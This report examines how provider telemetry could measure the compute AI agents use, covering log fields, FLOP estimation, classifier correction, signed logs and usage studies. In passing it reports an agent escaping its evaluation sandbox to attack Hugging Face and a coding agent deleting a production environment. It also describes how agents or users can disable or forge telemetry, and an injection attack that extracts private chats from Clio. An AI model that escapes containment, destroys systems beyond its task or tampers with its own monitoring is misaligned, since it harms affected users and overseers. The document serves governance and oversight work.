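# Tracking the Compute AI Agents Use: Provider Telemetry as a Governance Tool

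## What agent-initiated compute is and who can see it

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act over several steps, such as by running code or calling other services. The most familiar kind is the coding assistant that edits files and runs tests. Others answer customers, monitor servers or buy things. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that the field has no agreed definition and adopts one close to this. The most important feature for measurement is that a language model decides during the run which actions to take, in what order and how many. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) reports runs that ranged from a handful of steps to thousands. The same agent can also take different steps when it repeats a task, so nobody can tell from the task beforehand how much computing a run will use.

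Agent-initiated compute is the computing used for steps that an agent, not a person, decided to take. Providers hold most of the evidence about it. They are the companies that serve models, run agent products or rent out computing power, and a single run may involve a different company for each role. Their evidence is telemetry, the records a system automatically produces about its own operation, such as requests, job starts and charges.

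Governments and researchers want a figure for agent-initiated compute for several reasons. The most obvious is money. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control, estimates that one very active agent outputs more than five million tokens a day, which costs about $75. (A token is the unit of text a model reads or writes, and the usual unit of billing.) Another reason is misuse. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) cites a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets. People who worry about loss of control reason that a rogue agent would need machines to run on, and would have to pay for them, steal them or hide inside someone's existing allocation. Agents can also train models now,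 so part of AI research is now agent-initiated compute. Existing compute rules do not provide the figure. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the compute thresholds in the EU AI Act and similar regimes apply to training and impose no obligation on inference, which is the running of a trained model to produce output.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose an employee of a software company asks an agent to train a small model on old support tickets and report whether it answers customers better than the current one. The program around the agent sends this request to a language model. The model responds with a tool call, which is a request to use an outside function, in this case one that reads the ticket archive. The program runs the function, adds the result to the record, and sends it all back to the model, which produces the next tool call. Each round trip is a piece of inference.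 Because later calls include the earlier results, they tend to grow longer as the run goes on.

After a few dozen calls, the agent starts two subagents with narrower assignments. One cleans the tickets, and the other picks a machine and submits a training job to a company that rents out graphics processors. The model calls of all three agents count as the agents' own inference. The training job is triggered compute, which is any agent-initiated compute outside the agents' own inference.

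AI agents can already submit training jobs to rented processors with a user's approval. *We Got Claude to Fine-Tune an Open Source LLM* (2025) describes how Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, gave Claude Code instructions for submitting jobs to processors the company rents out. For a model of 0.6 billion parameters, the agent chose the cheapest suitable machine, at about $0.75 an hour, and estimated that training would take twenty minutes and cost thirty cents. It showed the user this plan, waited for approval, submitted the job and reported a job number. The user could then close the terminal while the training ran. For models of three to seven billion parameters, the suggested budget was $15 to $40.

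These sums are small, but a few lines of model output were enough to start the training job, and the length of that output has no fixed relation to the machine time the job used. Counting tokens would have missed nearly all of the compute used in training.

### Degrees of initiative

In the Hugging Face case, a person approved the step. Claude Code requires this approval for every action by default, but users can switch to automatic approval. The same job, on the same machine and at the same price, then becomes a step that the agent chose within an assigned task. An assigned task can leave the agent a lot of discretion. Bollinger and colleagues describe how a coding agent at the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS) was assigned a routine bug fix in December 2025 and decided to delete and rebuild the production environment, which caused a thirteen-hour outage.

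Scheduled runs put more distance between the person and the computing, because the person asks only once, perhaps months before a given run. Anthropic offers "routines", saved instructions that run on its cloud machines every hour, night or week, or whenever an event occurs, such as a proposed change to a code repository. They keep working when the user's laptop is closed, and no approval prompts appear during a run. Their actions on connected services appear under the user's name. Routines can also propose code changes, so in principle one run could trigger another.

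The extreme case is a run that no person asked for. The nearest public example is the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face. Chocron and colleagues recount that an OpenAI agent under evaluation escaped its closed test environment and attacked the platform. OpenAI had set up the evaluation, so only the attack and the computing used for it count as unrequested.

Any total depends on where along this range counting starts. Suppose the employee in the support-ticket example approved the training job but nothing else. Counting everything after the opening message includes all the model calls and the job. Counting only unapproved steps includes the calls but leaves out the job, which may be the largest item. Counting only runs that no person asked for gives zero. The definition of agent-initiated compute does not fully settle which count to use, because an approved step is both proposed by the agent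 and consented to by the person.

A recorded approval does not show that a person made a considered decision. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a reviewer faced with a lot of context and little time may approve steps without really judging them. Classifying the steps afterwards also introduces errors. When Anthropic had Claude judge whether a person was involved in individual tool calls, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human, but it sometimes found one where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates as an upper bound on human involvement, though they can also miss involvement when a customer reviews an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* uses an agent's code instead of logs, scoring it for its possible impact and built-in oversight without running the agent. These scores can show how much initiative a design permits,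 but not how much compute the agent used on a particular day.

### Which party sees what

The support-ticket request would leave records with up to six kinds of party, assuming that each has a part in it.

| Party | In view | Out of view |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer selling access directly | Text, time and account of each model call | What the tools really did; often, which calls belong to one run |
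| Host of another company's model | The same calls, for as long as its terms let it keep them | What the tools really did |
| Operator of the agent product | Linked calls for the whole run, subagents included | The training job, beyond what the agent reads back |
| Cloud company | Machine type, hours, power draw, customer account | Usually, whether an agent or a person placed the order |
| Deployer (whoever builds or runs the agent) | Steps, tool calls, token counts and charges | The hardware behind each model call |
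| Payment firm | Amount and payee; under new protocols, a sign that an agent took part | The purpose of the computing |

A model developer can see only what passes through its programming interface, the channel through which customers' software sends requests. Chocron and colleagues assume that the developer's log ties every call to a session, the series of requests that makes up one run. But Anthropic reports that it has no reliable way to group independent requests on its public interface into sessions, so the main agent and its two subagents could look like three unrelated programs on one account. Anthropic can follow a session from beginning to end in Claude Code, its own product. A record of an agent ordering an action also doesn't prove that the action happened. Anthropic could not determine whether the financial trades that Claude ordered on the public interface ever took place, and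 it believes that many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were tests.

If the customer reaches the model through another company, the developer cannot see even the calls. AWS offers other firms' models through a service called Bedrock and runs copies of them in accounts that the developers cannot enter. According to AWS's *Data protection* page, developers therefore have no access to the logs or to customers' prompts and the models' replies. AWS's own data retention varies by model. Its *Data retention* page, as of November 2026, provides for storing prompts and outputs for up to thirty days for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and AWS staff may review them. For Claude Opus 4.8, AWS stores neither. Eligible customers can get an exemption for the Fable models too. These terms change quickly. In June 2026, AWS still described a setting that let it share such data with model developers, but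 by November it called this a legacy setting and shared no data. A developer's statistics on its own model may therefore omit everything that customers ran through a host.

Operators of agent products have the best view of a whole run, though much of the activity can happen outside their systems. Claude Code sends its reasoning steps to Anthropic but can execute commands on the user's computer, where the detailed traces of those commands stay. Bollinger and colleagues note that when a software vendor builds an agent into a product it sells to many firms, the vendor sees activity across all its clients, and each client gets a filtered report of its own activity.

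Cloud companies have the best view of the jobs that agents trigger. They already record chip-hours, accelerator types, network layout, power draw and bandwidth for commercial reasons, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sets out, although each company's records cover only its own machines. It is harder for them to tell whether a person or an agent made a request. AWS warns that agents on a developer's computer often use that developer's credentials and can make thousands of calls in seconds. AWS can mark agents' requests only when they pass through a server that it manages and that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. It then attaches one marker showing that the request came through such a server and another naming the server. Customers who run their own MCP servers must add labels themselves, and requests that an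 agent makes by typing commands into a shell are not marked at all. The markers also don't show how much initiative the agent took, since a step that a person approved carries the same markers as one that nobody looked at.

Inference volume is a doubtful substitute for such markers. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) finds it uncertain whether misuse would involve unusual enough amounts of inference for cloud companies to spot it.

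The deployer can have the fullest record, including the agent's inputs, outputs, token use and exact tool calls at each step. But Bollinger and colleagues found that in practice these traces are scattered across several servers, stored in vendors' own formats and inaccessible to outsiders.

Payment firms are changing their records to distinguish purchases by agents from purchases by people. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by agents, separates "human present" purchases, where the user approves the final checkout, from "human not present" ones, where the user signs limits in advance and the agent buys within them. The merchant receives proof that the purchase of the particular goods was authorised. A separate payment record goes to the firm that supplies the payment credential, the merchant's payment processor and, where one is involved, the card network. The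 project's overview, *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, says this record can signal that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. In October 2025, Visa announced a protocol that helps merchants recognise agents that intend to buy. These measures would detect an agent that opens an account and pays for a server, but not the support-ticket job if the employer already had a cloud account and paid one monthly bill for people and agents together.

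Those affected by an agent's actions can see the actions but not the model calls behind them, and the company that serves the model cannot see what happened outside. Chocron and colleagues call this an observability gap. In the 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face had detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI had separately noticed odd activity in its evaluation, but neither company's records alone linked the attack to its source. The companies made the connection when they brought their investigations together.

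### Open-weight models on private machines

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so that anyone can download and run it. An agent that uses such a model on its operator's own hardware makes no calls to a model provider. Bollinger and colleagues say this set-up has no billing relationship and no third party that can see what the agent is doing. Anyone with access to the machine can still find traces of the agent's activity there.

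Use of an open-weight model is completely hidden from providers only when the model runs on private hardware. Companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI serve open models over the internet and can tie calls to an account, much as the developer of a closed model can. When someone rents bare servers to run an open model, the cloud company has a record of the machine-hours, but no provider has a token count.

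How much agent activity runs on operators' own hardware is unknown. Practitioners interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues tended to play it down: one said a frontier-class system needs at least eight to sixteen graphics processors, and another described the reasoning of models on consumer machines costing under $5,000 as "extremely limited". They expected rising hardware prices to push capable agents further towards the cloud. Ansari sees the opposite trend, as compression fits capabilities that once needed a data centre onto consumer hardware. The interviewees' argument is also more about price than motive, and an operator with something to hide may accept a weaker model or pay for the processors. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, rates the highest-stakes uses as likely to escape monitoring by model and agent providers. Provider telemetry cannot show how much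 of this activity exists, because these runs produce none unless the agent orders a job on rented machines. The cloud company would then have a record of the job, but no model provider would have a record of the agent.

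## How logs can be turned into a measure of agent compute

An analyst with access to the right logs can estimate agent compute in six steps: identify agent traffic, link requests into sessions, attribute each step to a person or an agent, convert tokens into arithmetic operations, add the computing that agents triggered elsewhere, and remove double counting. Each step uses specific log fields and is prone to a specific kind of error.

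### Shared names for log fields

Many of the fields have standard names from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for software telemetry. According to the database vendor Greptime (2026), the project's generative AI group began in April 2024 by trying to agree on names for the model, the token counts and the response time. The conventions now also cover agents. They divide a run into "spans", each of which records one operation and its start and end times. The spans for model calls and tool calls are nested under a span for the agent's whole run. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists fields for the agent's identifier, the session, the model and the tokens. The conventions call for a session identifier only when the software has one, and they recommend token counts without requiring them, so a log can follow the conventions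 and still lack the numbers an analyst needs.

The names may also change. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, marked them as "Development", and had made no official release by 21 August. Software makers follow the conventions unevenly. Kovrr's *The Three Questions Every AI Telemetry Claim Should Survive* (2026) describes a test in which five coding agents did the same task. The share of span fields with standard AI names ranged from 5% to 100%. One agent called its input token count `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` and another called it `input_tokens`, so a query written for the standard name found nothing from the second agent and gave no error. Kovrr has a reason to look for faults because it sells a product that checks agents' records against other sources, but anyone who runs the same agents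 can check the field names.

### Finding agent traffic and linking it into sessions

The best sign of an agent is an explicit label, such as an agent identifier or the operation name `invoke_agent`. Without a label, the analyst can look at the tools listed in the request. A request that includes a command line and a file editor almost certainly comes from an agent. But many chatbots have a single web-search tool, so counting every request with a tool list would overcount agents. This test also misses some agents, because the program around the model extracts commands from ordinary text and never declares a tool. The provider receives the tool list with every request, but deployers' logs often lack it because OpenTelemetry advises against recording such large data by default.

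To link requests into sessions, an analyst needs an identifier shared by every request in a session. *Agent Runtime Telemetry System* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, would require one. Each task would get a unique trace identifier, which its subagents would inherit. Each operation within the task would also record its own identifier and that of the operation that started it. With these fields, an analyst could reconstruct the whole support-ticket run, including both subagents and the call that submitted the training job.

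Without identifiers that link related calls, the usual error is to split one run into several, a problem Anthropic has on its public interface. Splitting a run does not change its token total, but it makes the next step unreliable. If the user approved a plan in the main agent's session, the subagents' calls are no longer linked to that approval and look unapproved. The opposite error, combining unrelated work into one run, occurs when a program reuses one session label for months. Anthropic addresses this in Cowork, its agent for general office work, with a `prompt.id` field that links every event that follows from a single user prompt, so an analyst can separate the activity that followed each prompt.

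The software that runs an agent also limits which records are available to link. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a system for supervising agents as they run, distinguishes two kinds of framework. Some, such as LangChain, let outside code attach to each internal event, so a monitor can record an agent's plans and the subagents it starts. Others are thin wrappers around a model's interface and mainly reveal actions, such as tool calls.

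### Attributing steps to a person or an agent

Kovrr checked OpenTelemetry's 63 standard AI fields and four MCP fields and found none for approval, consent or permission. Four of the five agents in its test recorded approvals under their own field names. Google's Gemini CLI recorded the most detail, distinguishing approvals by a person from automatic ones. GitHub Copilot CLI, which followed the conventions most closely, recorded no approvals. An analyst who keeps only the standard fields would therefore lose the best evidence of who took each step.

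The `decision_source` field in Anthropic's agent telemetry is an example of such evidence. It shows whether a decision came from a configuration setting, a hook (a script that runs automatically at a set point) or the user. User approvals can be temporary or permanent, and the usual error is to treat a permanent approval like a temporary one. A person gives a permanent approval once, but it may cover hundreds of later steps that the person never saw.

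When an agent acts in a cloud account, the log also records the credential it used, which is useful unless the agent borrowed a person's. Microsoft's sign-in service for organisations, Entra ID, can give agents their own identities. Microsoft says its audit log then has an `agentType` property, and any value except `notAgentic` means that an agent was involved. Another property links each running copy of an agent to the template it came from, so a company can add up the activity of all copies. However, agents can sign in with their own permissions or with a user's delegated ones, and their sign-ins may be spread across four separate logs, so an analyst who searches only one could miss some.

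On hosted infrastructure, the company sets the role that an agent uses. On laptops, the developer chooses the role for a coding assistant, and AWS recommends giving agents separate, narrower roles. Callers cannot forge the markers that AWS's managed MCP servers attach to agents' requests, because AWS adds them inside its own service. The labels that customers add on their own servers are only as trustworthy as the server's code. The AWS training exercise *CloudTrail* teaches customers to search the account's activity log for one of AWS's markers, `CalledViaAWSMCP`.

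Credentials and markers do not show whether a person approved a step, so the analyst has to combine them with the approval record before applying any of the counting rules from the previous section.

### Converting tokens into operations

The usual unit for amounts of AI compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. For each token it processes, a model uses each active parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which gives the standard estimate:

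inference FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

Active parameters are the learned numbers that the model uses for a given token. Many large models send each token through only some of their parts, so the active parameters can be a small fraction of the total. Using the total instead is a common mistake. For 5 million tokens on a model with 100 billion active parameters, the estimate is 2 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^6, or 10^18 FLOP.

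The compute estimate uses the token counts and the model's name from the logs. It also needs the model's parameter count, which developers of closed models often keep secret. Outsiders then have to guess it, and a guess of twice the true count doubles the estimate. The model's name should come from the response, since some services redirect requests to a different model. OpenTelemetry has one field for the model requested and another for the model that produced the response.

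The largest error usually comes from counting cached text as if the model had processed it again. An agent's later calls repeat most of the text in earlier ones, so providers store the intermediate results for that text and reuse them. OpenTelemetry's input count includes cached tokens, so the analyst must subtract the number read from the cache, which is recorded in a separate field.

Suppose a run of fifty calls starts with 10,000 input tokens and adds 2,000 with every call. The input counts add up to 2.95 million tokens, but only 108,000 of these are new. On the model with 100 billion active parameters, counting all input tokens gives 5.9 × 10^17 FLOP, while counting only the new ones gives 2.2 × 10^16, a 27-fold difference. The lower figure assumes that the cache always works. Providers delete cached text after a while, so an agent that waits an hour for a test to finish may have to process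 its whole history again. When this happens, the cache field shows zero tokens read from the cache.

Long contexts, by contrast, raise the estimate. The formula leaves out attention, the operation by which a model relates each new token to all the earlier ones. In a standard design, attention adds about 4 × layers × width × context length FLOP for each token, where width is the number of values the model uses to represent a token. In a model with 80 layers and a width of 10,000, which has roughly 100 billion parameters, attention takes as much compute as everything else combined once the context reaches about 62,000 tokens. Caching does not remove this compute, because the model must still relate new tokens to the cached text. In the fifty-call run, attention adds about 1.9 × 10^16 FLOP, which nearly doubles the corrected estimate to 4 × 10^16. Attention adds less in many recent models, where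 some layers relate each token only to nearby earlier ones.

### Adding triggered compute

To measure triggered compute, the analyst needs the cloud company's records of the job or machine identifier, the type and number of accelerators (chips such as graphics processors), the start and end times, and the credential used to place the order. Multiplying the number of accelerators by the running time in seconds and by each accelerator's effective speed in FLOP per second gives the total FLOP.

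Suppose the support-ticket agents processed 5 million tokens on the model with 100 billion active parameters, and their training job ran for three hours on eight accelerators at an effective 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each.

| Item | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' own inference | 2 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^6 | 1.0 × 10^18 |
| Training job | 8 × 10,800 × 4 × 10^14 | 3.5 × 10^19 |
| Total | | 3.6 × 10^19 |

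Token logs would capture less than 3% of the run's total compute. If the analyst excludes the job because the employee approved it, the run's measured compute falls to 10^18 FLOP, about 1/36 of the full figure.

The most common error is to use the accelerator's advertised peak speed. Training jobs often reach less than half of it because chips wait for data and for each other, and a machine the agent left on by mistake does no useful arithmetic. Cloud companies rarely know the effective speed of a customer's job, though power draw gives a rough indication. The deployer can check the estimate using the model's size and training data, since training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. A model with 7 billion parameters that trains on 800 million tokens, counting repeated passes over the data, needs about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP, close to the figure in the table.

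The share of compute that token logs cover also depends on whether it is measured in machine time or operations. When a model generates text one token at a time, its chips spend much of the time waiting for data from memory. If the agents' model calls ran at a tenth of the training job's effective speed, they would take about 7 accelerator-hours, compared with 24 for the job. Token logs would then cover about 22% of the machine time but under 3% of the operations. People concerned about chip supply may prefer to measure machine time, but comparing runs with legal thresholds requires counting operations, because those thresholds are set in FLOP.

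An agent's own telemetry is a poor guide to the jobs it triggers, because it records the agent's commands but not their effects. In Kovrr's test, OpenAI's Codex recorded both a command and its full output, but not whether the command had changed anything. The job's own software may send no telemetry either. Claude Code doesn't pass its telemetry settings on to the programs it starts, according to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, so a training script reports to the company's collector only if someone sets this up separately. Microsoft's general guidance for companies, *Observability for Generative AI and agentic AI systems*, advises logging identities, run identifiers and each tool call with its arguments and outputs. But the measures it names are token use, response time, error rate and the volume of requests or tool calls, none of which shows how many hours a rented machine ran.

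### Removing double counting

OpenTelemetry recommends recording token counts on the span for an agent's whole run, and the spans for its model calls can have them too. Adding up every span would then count the same tokens twice, or more than twice if the main agent's total includes its subagents. The analyst can avoid this by adding up only the model-call spans and keeping one record for each response identifier. A failed call and its retry may look like duplicates, but both used compute if the model processed the text both times.

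Two companies can also record the same call. Wang, Liu and colleagues want telemetry from both the agent's software and the network gateway its requests pass through, joined by the shared trace identifier. Without that identifier, adding the two sources would count each call twice. Their draft also requires input and output counts to use the same time windows. If one log assigns a call to the hour it started and another to the hour it ended, a call that spans two hours can be counted in both or in neither.

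Overlap between tokens and machine time is harder to spot. If the support-ticket agent tests its new model on the rented machine, the machine-hours already include that inference. The same is true when a whole agent runs on an open-weight model on rented servers. In both cases, the analyst should count either the tokens or the machine-hours, not both, and can find the overlap using the machine's identifier field.

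### Correcting for classifier error

When logs have no approval field, analysts may use a classifier, often another language model, to label each request as autonomous or not. Because most requests are not autonomous, even a small error rate can badly distort the result. Suppose that 2% of 100,000 requests are autonomous and the classifier is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It correctly flags 1,900 of the 2,000 autonomous requests, but it also wrongly flags 4,900 of the other 98,000. In total it flags 6,800 requests, or 6.8%, which is more than three times the true share, and nearly three-quarters of those flags are mistakes.

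Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978:

true share = (raw share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the fraction of autonomous requests that the classifier flags, and specificity is the fraction of other requests that it does not flag. In the example, (0.068 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.95 − 1) gives 0.02, the true share.

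The correction assumes that the analyst knows both rates and that they are the same in real traffic as in the sample used to measure them. They often differ, because new agents and new kinds of work keep appearing. When autonomous requests are rare, the result is very sensitive to the specificity. If the analyst used a specificity of 95% but the true value were 94%, the corrected share would be 3.1% instead of 2%. If the true value were 96%, the corrected share would be 0.9%. A raw share below 5% would produce a negative corrected share, which means that the assumed rates are wrong or the sample is too small.

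The formula also needs the classifier's error rates for each true kind of request. Evaluators often instead publish how often the classifier was right when it gave a particular answer, as Anthropic did when it checked Claude's judgments about human involvement. That rate depends on how common autonomous requests are, so it doesn't carry over to different traffic and can't be used in the formula. Requests from the same session also tend to share errors, so ten thousand requests from fifty sessions give much less certainty than ten thousand unrelated ones.

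Even a perfect correction gives only a share of requests, and agents' requests may be longer than other requests. If autonomous requests in the example used ten times as many tokens as the rest, they would make up 2% of requests but 17% of tokens. The analyst can apply the same formula to tokens, using error rates also weighted by request length. The correction can't identify which flagged requests were actually autonomous, so it helps with statistics but not with investigating a particular agent.

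### Records kept by providers and records sent by agents

Everything so far assumes the records are complete. The safety of that assumption depends on who writes them. Providers keep some records on their own systems, such as the log of model calls used for billing. Other records come from the agent's software, which runs on the deployer's machine and sends reports to a collector the deployer chooses.

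A user or an agent with access to the settings can switch off the second kind. All five agents in Kovrr's test read their telemetry settings from a file or variable that the developer controls. When telemetry is off, the data looks the same as if no one had used the agent. Claude Code sends nothing to a company's collector until someone turns telemetry on. Administrators can turn it on for all users and lock the destination, but Anthropic notes that a developer can still disable one type of record unless the administrator locks that setting too. Before version 2.1.217, developers could also redirect some records to a different collector. None of these settings affects Anthropic's own log of the model calls.

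Kovrr suggests checking whether the party being observed writes the log, whether the log is complete or only a sample, and whether it records attempts or outcomes. AWS's CloudTrail does well on all three criteria. AWS writes the log, which includes every event in which someone creates or changes a resource and records whether AWS allowed the action. AWS says CloudTrail also captures every call to the company's own MCP server. However, customers must turn on and pay for records of individual reads and writes of data. Provider-side records can also be sampled. The draft by Wang and colleagues requires network gateways to support sampling, and an analyst who doesn't know the sampling rate can't estimate the full count.

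Providers can also keep records for only a short time. Microsoft states that nobody can change or delete entries in its sign-in logs, but according to its monitoring FAQ, it keeps activity logs for only 7 to 30 days, depending on the customer's licence. A deployer who wants a yearly figure has to export the logs before that period ends.

The agent's own records remain useful because they hold details that providers often lack, especially approvals and the links between subagents. A deployer can check them against the provider's records. If the provider bills an account for 5 million tokens and the agent's telemetry records only 3 million, the other 2 million came from software that wasn't reporting. This check is no longer independent when an AI company measures its own internal use, because the same company produces both sets of records.

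### Signed logs and how well they work

Cryptographic signatures can make a log harder to tamper with. The software that writes the log computes a hash of each batch of records, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters any part of the batch, and signs it with a secret key. If each batch also includes the previous batch's hash, the batches form a chain, and removing an earlier batch or reordering batches breaks it. Someone could still delete the most recent batches without breaking the chain, so the system also needs to regularly save the latest hash somewhere the log's keeper can't access.

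*Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) presents a log of this kind. The log is designed for agents that diagnose faults in computer systems, so its records describe servers and services rather than the agents, but the same protection would work for records of job starts. It was tested on two demonstration applications, a hotel booking system with 18 services and a shop with 14. In 500 trials that flipped bits, left out records, created gaps between batches or cut off the end of the log, the logging system detected every change. The signatures and checkpoints added less than one byte per record.

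He and Yu also tested whether a log can prove that something did not happen. This matters for compute because a regulator may want to confirm that a company's agents started no training jobs in a certain month. In their scheme, an empty search result counts as proof only if the signatures are valid, the chain is unbroken, no sequence numbers are missing and the end of the log matches an independent checkpoint. The log gave the right answer to all 60 questions about services that had stayed healthy while a neighbouring system failed. With ordinary logs, agents blamed the healthy service in 26.7% of cases. When they cut network connections in 30 further trials, the system reported a gap or a missing end each time and never reported that nothing had happened.

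The perfect scores are not very surprising, because the tests changed the log in ways that hash chains are designed to detect. The guarantee also covers only events that the software was set up to record. He and Yu exclude compromised machines, stolen keys, a dishonest collector and anything that an application omits before the record reaches the logging software. If an agent started a job through an unmonitored route, the log would omit that job and still pass every check.

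In *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Pathak and Jain (2026) tested logs of agents' own activity. In their system, agents' records carry signatures, and a central service checks them and can restrict or isolate an agent that breaks a rule. They ran five agents that processed orders for an online shop, with one misconfigured to send personal data to the wrong region. In each of ten runs, they planted 25 violations among 500 operations. The system stopped 98.3% of the violations before the operation finished, so about four of the 250 got through. A set-up with standard telemetry and a dashboard stopped 27.1%.

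The researchers also report 99.7% on 12,000 traces from 48 hours of operation without planted violations. This figure is harder to interpret because the 37 or so misses are 0.3% of all traces, which suggests that they divided by traces rather than by violations. If most traces contained no violation, the system stopped less than 99.7% of violations.

The attacks on the log itself are more relevant to measuring compute. The system detected 98.7% of forged records and 99.1% of replayed ones, which are old, valid records that an attacker sends again. When Pathak and Jain removed the signatures, the share of violations that escaped rose from 0.3% to 5.7%. If the system blocked high-risk operations when it couldn't verify records, 1.3% of forgeries got past it, but availability fell by 8.2% during the attack. If it let those operations continue, 18.4% of forgeries got past.

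Missing records were the hardest to detect, and they are the most damaging to a compute total. Pathak and Jain first looked for unusually low event counts, but this detected only 71% of omissions because many agents normally work in bursts. They then trained a statistical model on 8,000 normal traces to learn which events usually follow which, and used it to flag improbable sequences. This detected 92.3% of omissions. It missed the rest mainly when agents retried or recovered from errors in ways that did not appear in the training traces.

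False alarms limit the method's use for counting. Pathak and Jain set the threshold so that the least probable 5% of normal training sequences fell below it, so about 5% of normal sequences in use would also trigger alerts. If one sequence in a hundred had a missing record, about five in six alerts would be false. The Rogan–Gladen correction could still estimate how many sequences had missing records, but not how much compute went unrecorded.

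Pathak and Jain's tests were also small and fairly undemanding. Only the five-agent system used live models, with all its agents built in LangChain. The violations followed known patterns at a fixed rate, and none involved compute. Pathak and Jain say they do not know how their system would perform against an agent that adapts to it, and that stolen keys would defeat the signatures. An agent that controls the machine where its own key is stored could sign a false record or write none. A cloud company that signs its own job records avoids this problem because the agent never has access to the key.

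## What model providers' usage logs have shown

Anthropic and OpenAI have published the most detailed studies of how their customers use agents. These studies measure how long agents work, how often people approve or interrupt them, which tools the agents call and, in a few cases, how token use compares between groups. Neither company has reported how much compute the agents used, in FLOP or in machine-hours.

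### Anthropic's two sources

Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* in February 2026, and its later work builds on that study. The study uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public interface, where thousands of customers run agents they designed themselves, as well as whole sessions of Claude Code.

Calls through the public interface cover many kinds of agent, but Anthropic can't reliably link them into sessions, so it could only study them individually. Matching requests by shared text might link a simple agent's calls, but it would fail when the customer's software shortens the history between calls or when a subagent starts with a fresh history. Anthropic therefore had Claude judge each tool call from the instructions and conversation that came before it.

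Companies have a similar problem when they route their agents' model calls through a gateway, a proxy that records each request. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026), which proposes a common record format for coding agents, notes that gateway logs show which model handled a request but not which session or task it belonged to. Even a complete session may cover only part of a task, because a developer can spend several sessions fixing one bug.

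### How the analysis tool groups records

To protect privacy, Anthropic's researchers used a tool called Clio instead of reading the records directly. Anthropic has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) built the original version to study chats and describe it in *Clio*.

The tool first has a model answer set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted done, while leaving out personal details. It computes simpler attributes, such as the number of turns, directly. Another model converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and a standard algorithm groups answers with similar embeddings. A model then writes a title and a short summary for each group based on a sample from it. The tool discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and another model removes any summary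 that still contains private information. Analysts see only the remaining groups, arranged from broad categories to narrow ones.

In the February study, Anthropic applied this approach to tool calls. Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores within each group of similar calls. Routine system health checks scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while calls that retrieved patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Anthropic uses these scores to compare actions, not as precise measurements.

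Tamkin and colleagues tested the tool on 19,476 synthetic chats whose topics they already knew. It assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that the tool can sort chats by topic. Judging whether a person is supervising an agent is harder, because the evidence may not be in the record.

The wording of the questions also affects the results. Describing a pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic (2026) explains that a badly phrased question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic's own teams revise their questions over several weeks. The outside researchers instead tested theirs on a public collection of chats, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

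The minimum group sizes protect customers, but they also hide unusual agents. If only a few customers use Claude for a task, that task does not appear in the results. This matters little for a study of common uses but more for measuring compute, because a single customer running thousands of agents day and night could use a large share of the total without its task appearing in the results.

The privacy protections have weaknesses too. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by adding conversations designed to make it reveal details from other people's conversations. They recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the synthetic medical chats they targeted. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and told them it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. It also reported that outside testers had failed to identify any users in its pilot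 data. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not consider outsiders who add conversations. If they are right, Anthropic has a reason to publish less detail about agents, or to adopt methods with formal privacy guarantees.

### How long agents run and how closely people watch them

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works alone by timing each turn from when Claude started until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and had stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over the previous few months. But the 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in about October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

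The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause, and that users were also trusting the tool more and giving it more ambitious tasks. The data cannot separate these causes because the users were also changing. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. Anthropic suggests that the new users used the tool differently, and that people moved from hobby projects over the holidays to narrower tasks at work.

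*AI Agent Autonomy*, by jellyfishresearch, reports Claude Code use by session, which can contain several turns. Telemetry from a software vendor's customers showed a median session of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. Anthropic later found that a typical session has about four turns, and four turns of 45 seconds would take three minutes. The two sources therefore probably define sessions differently or cover different kinds of user, so their percentiles should not be combined into one trend.

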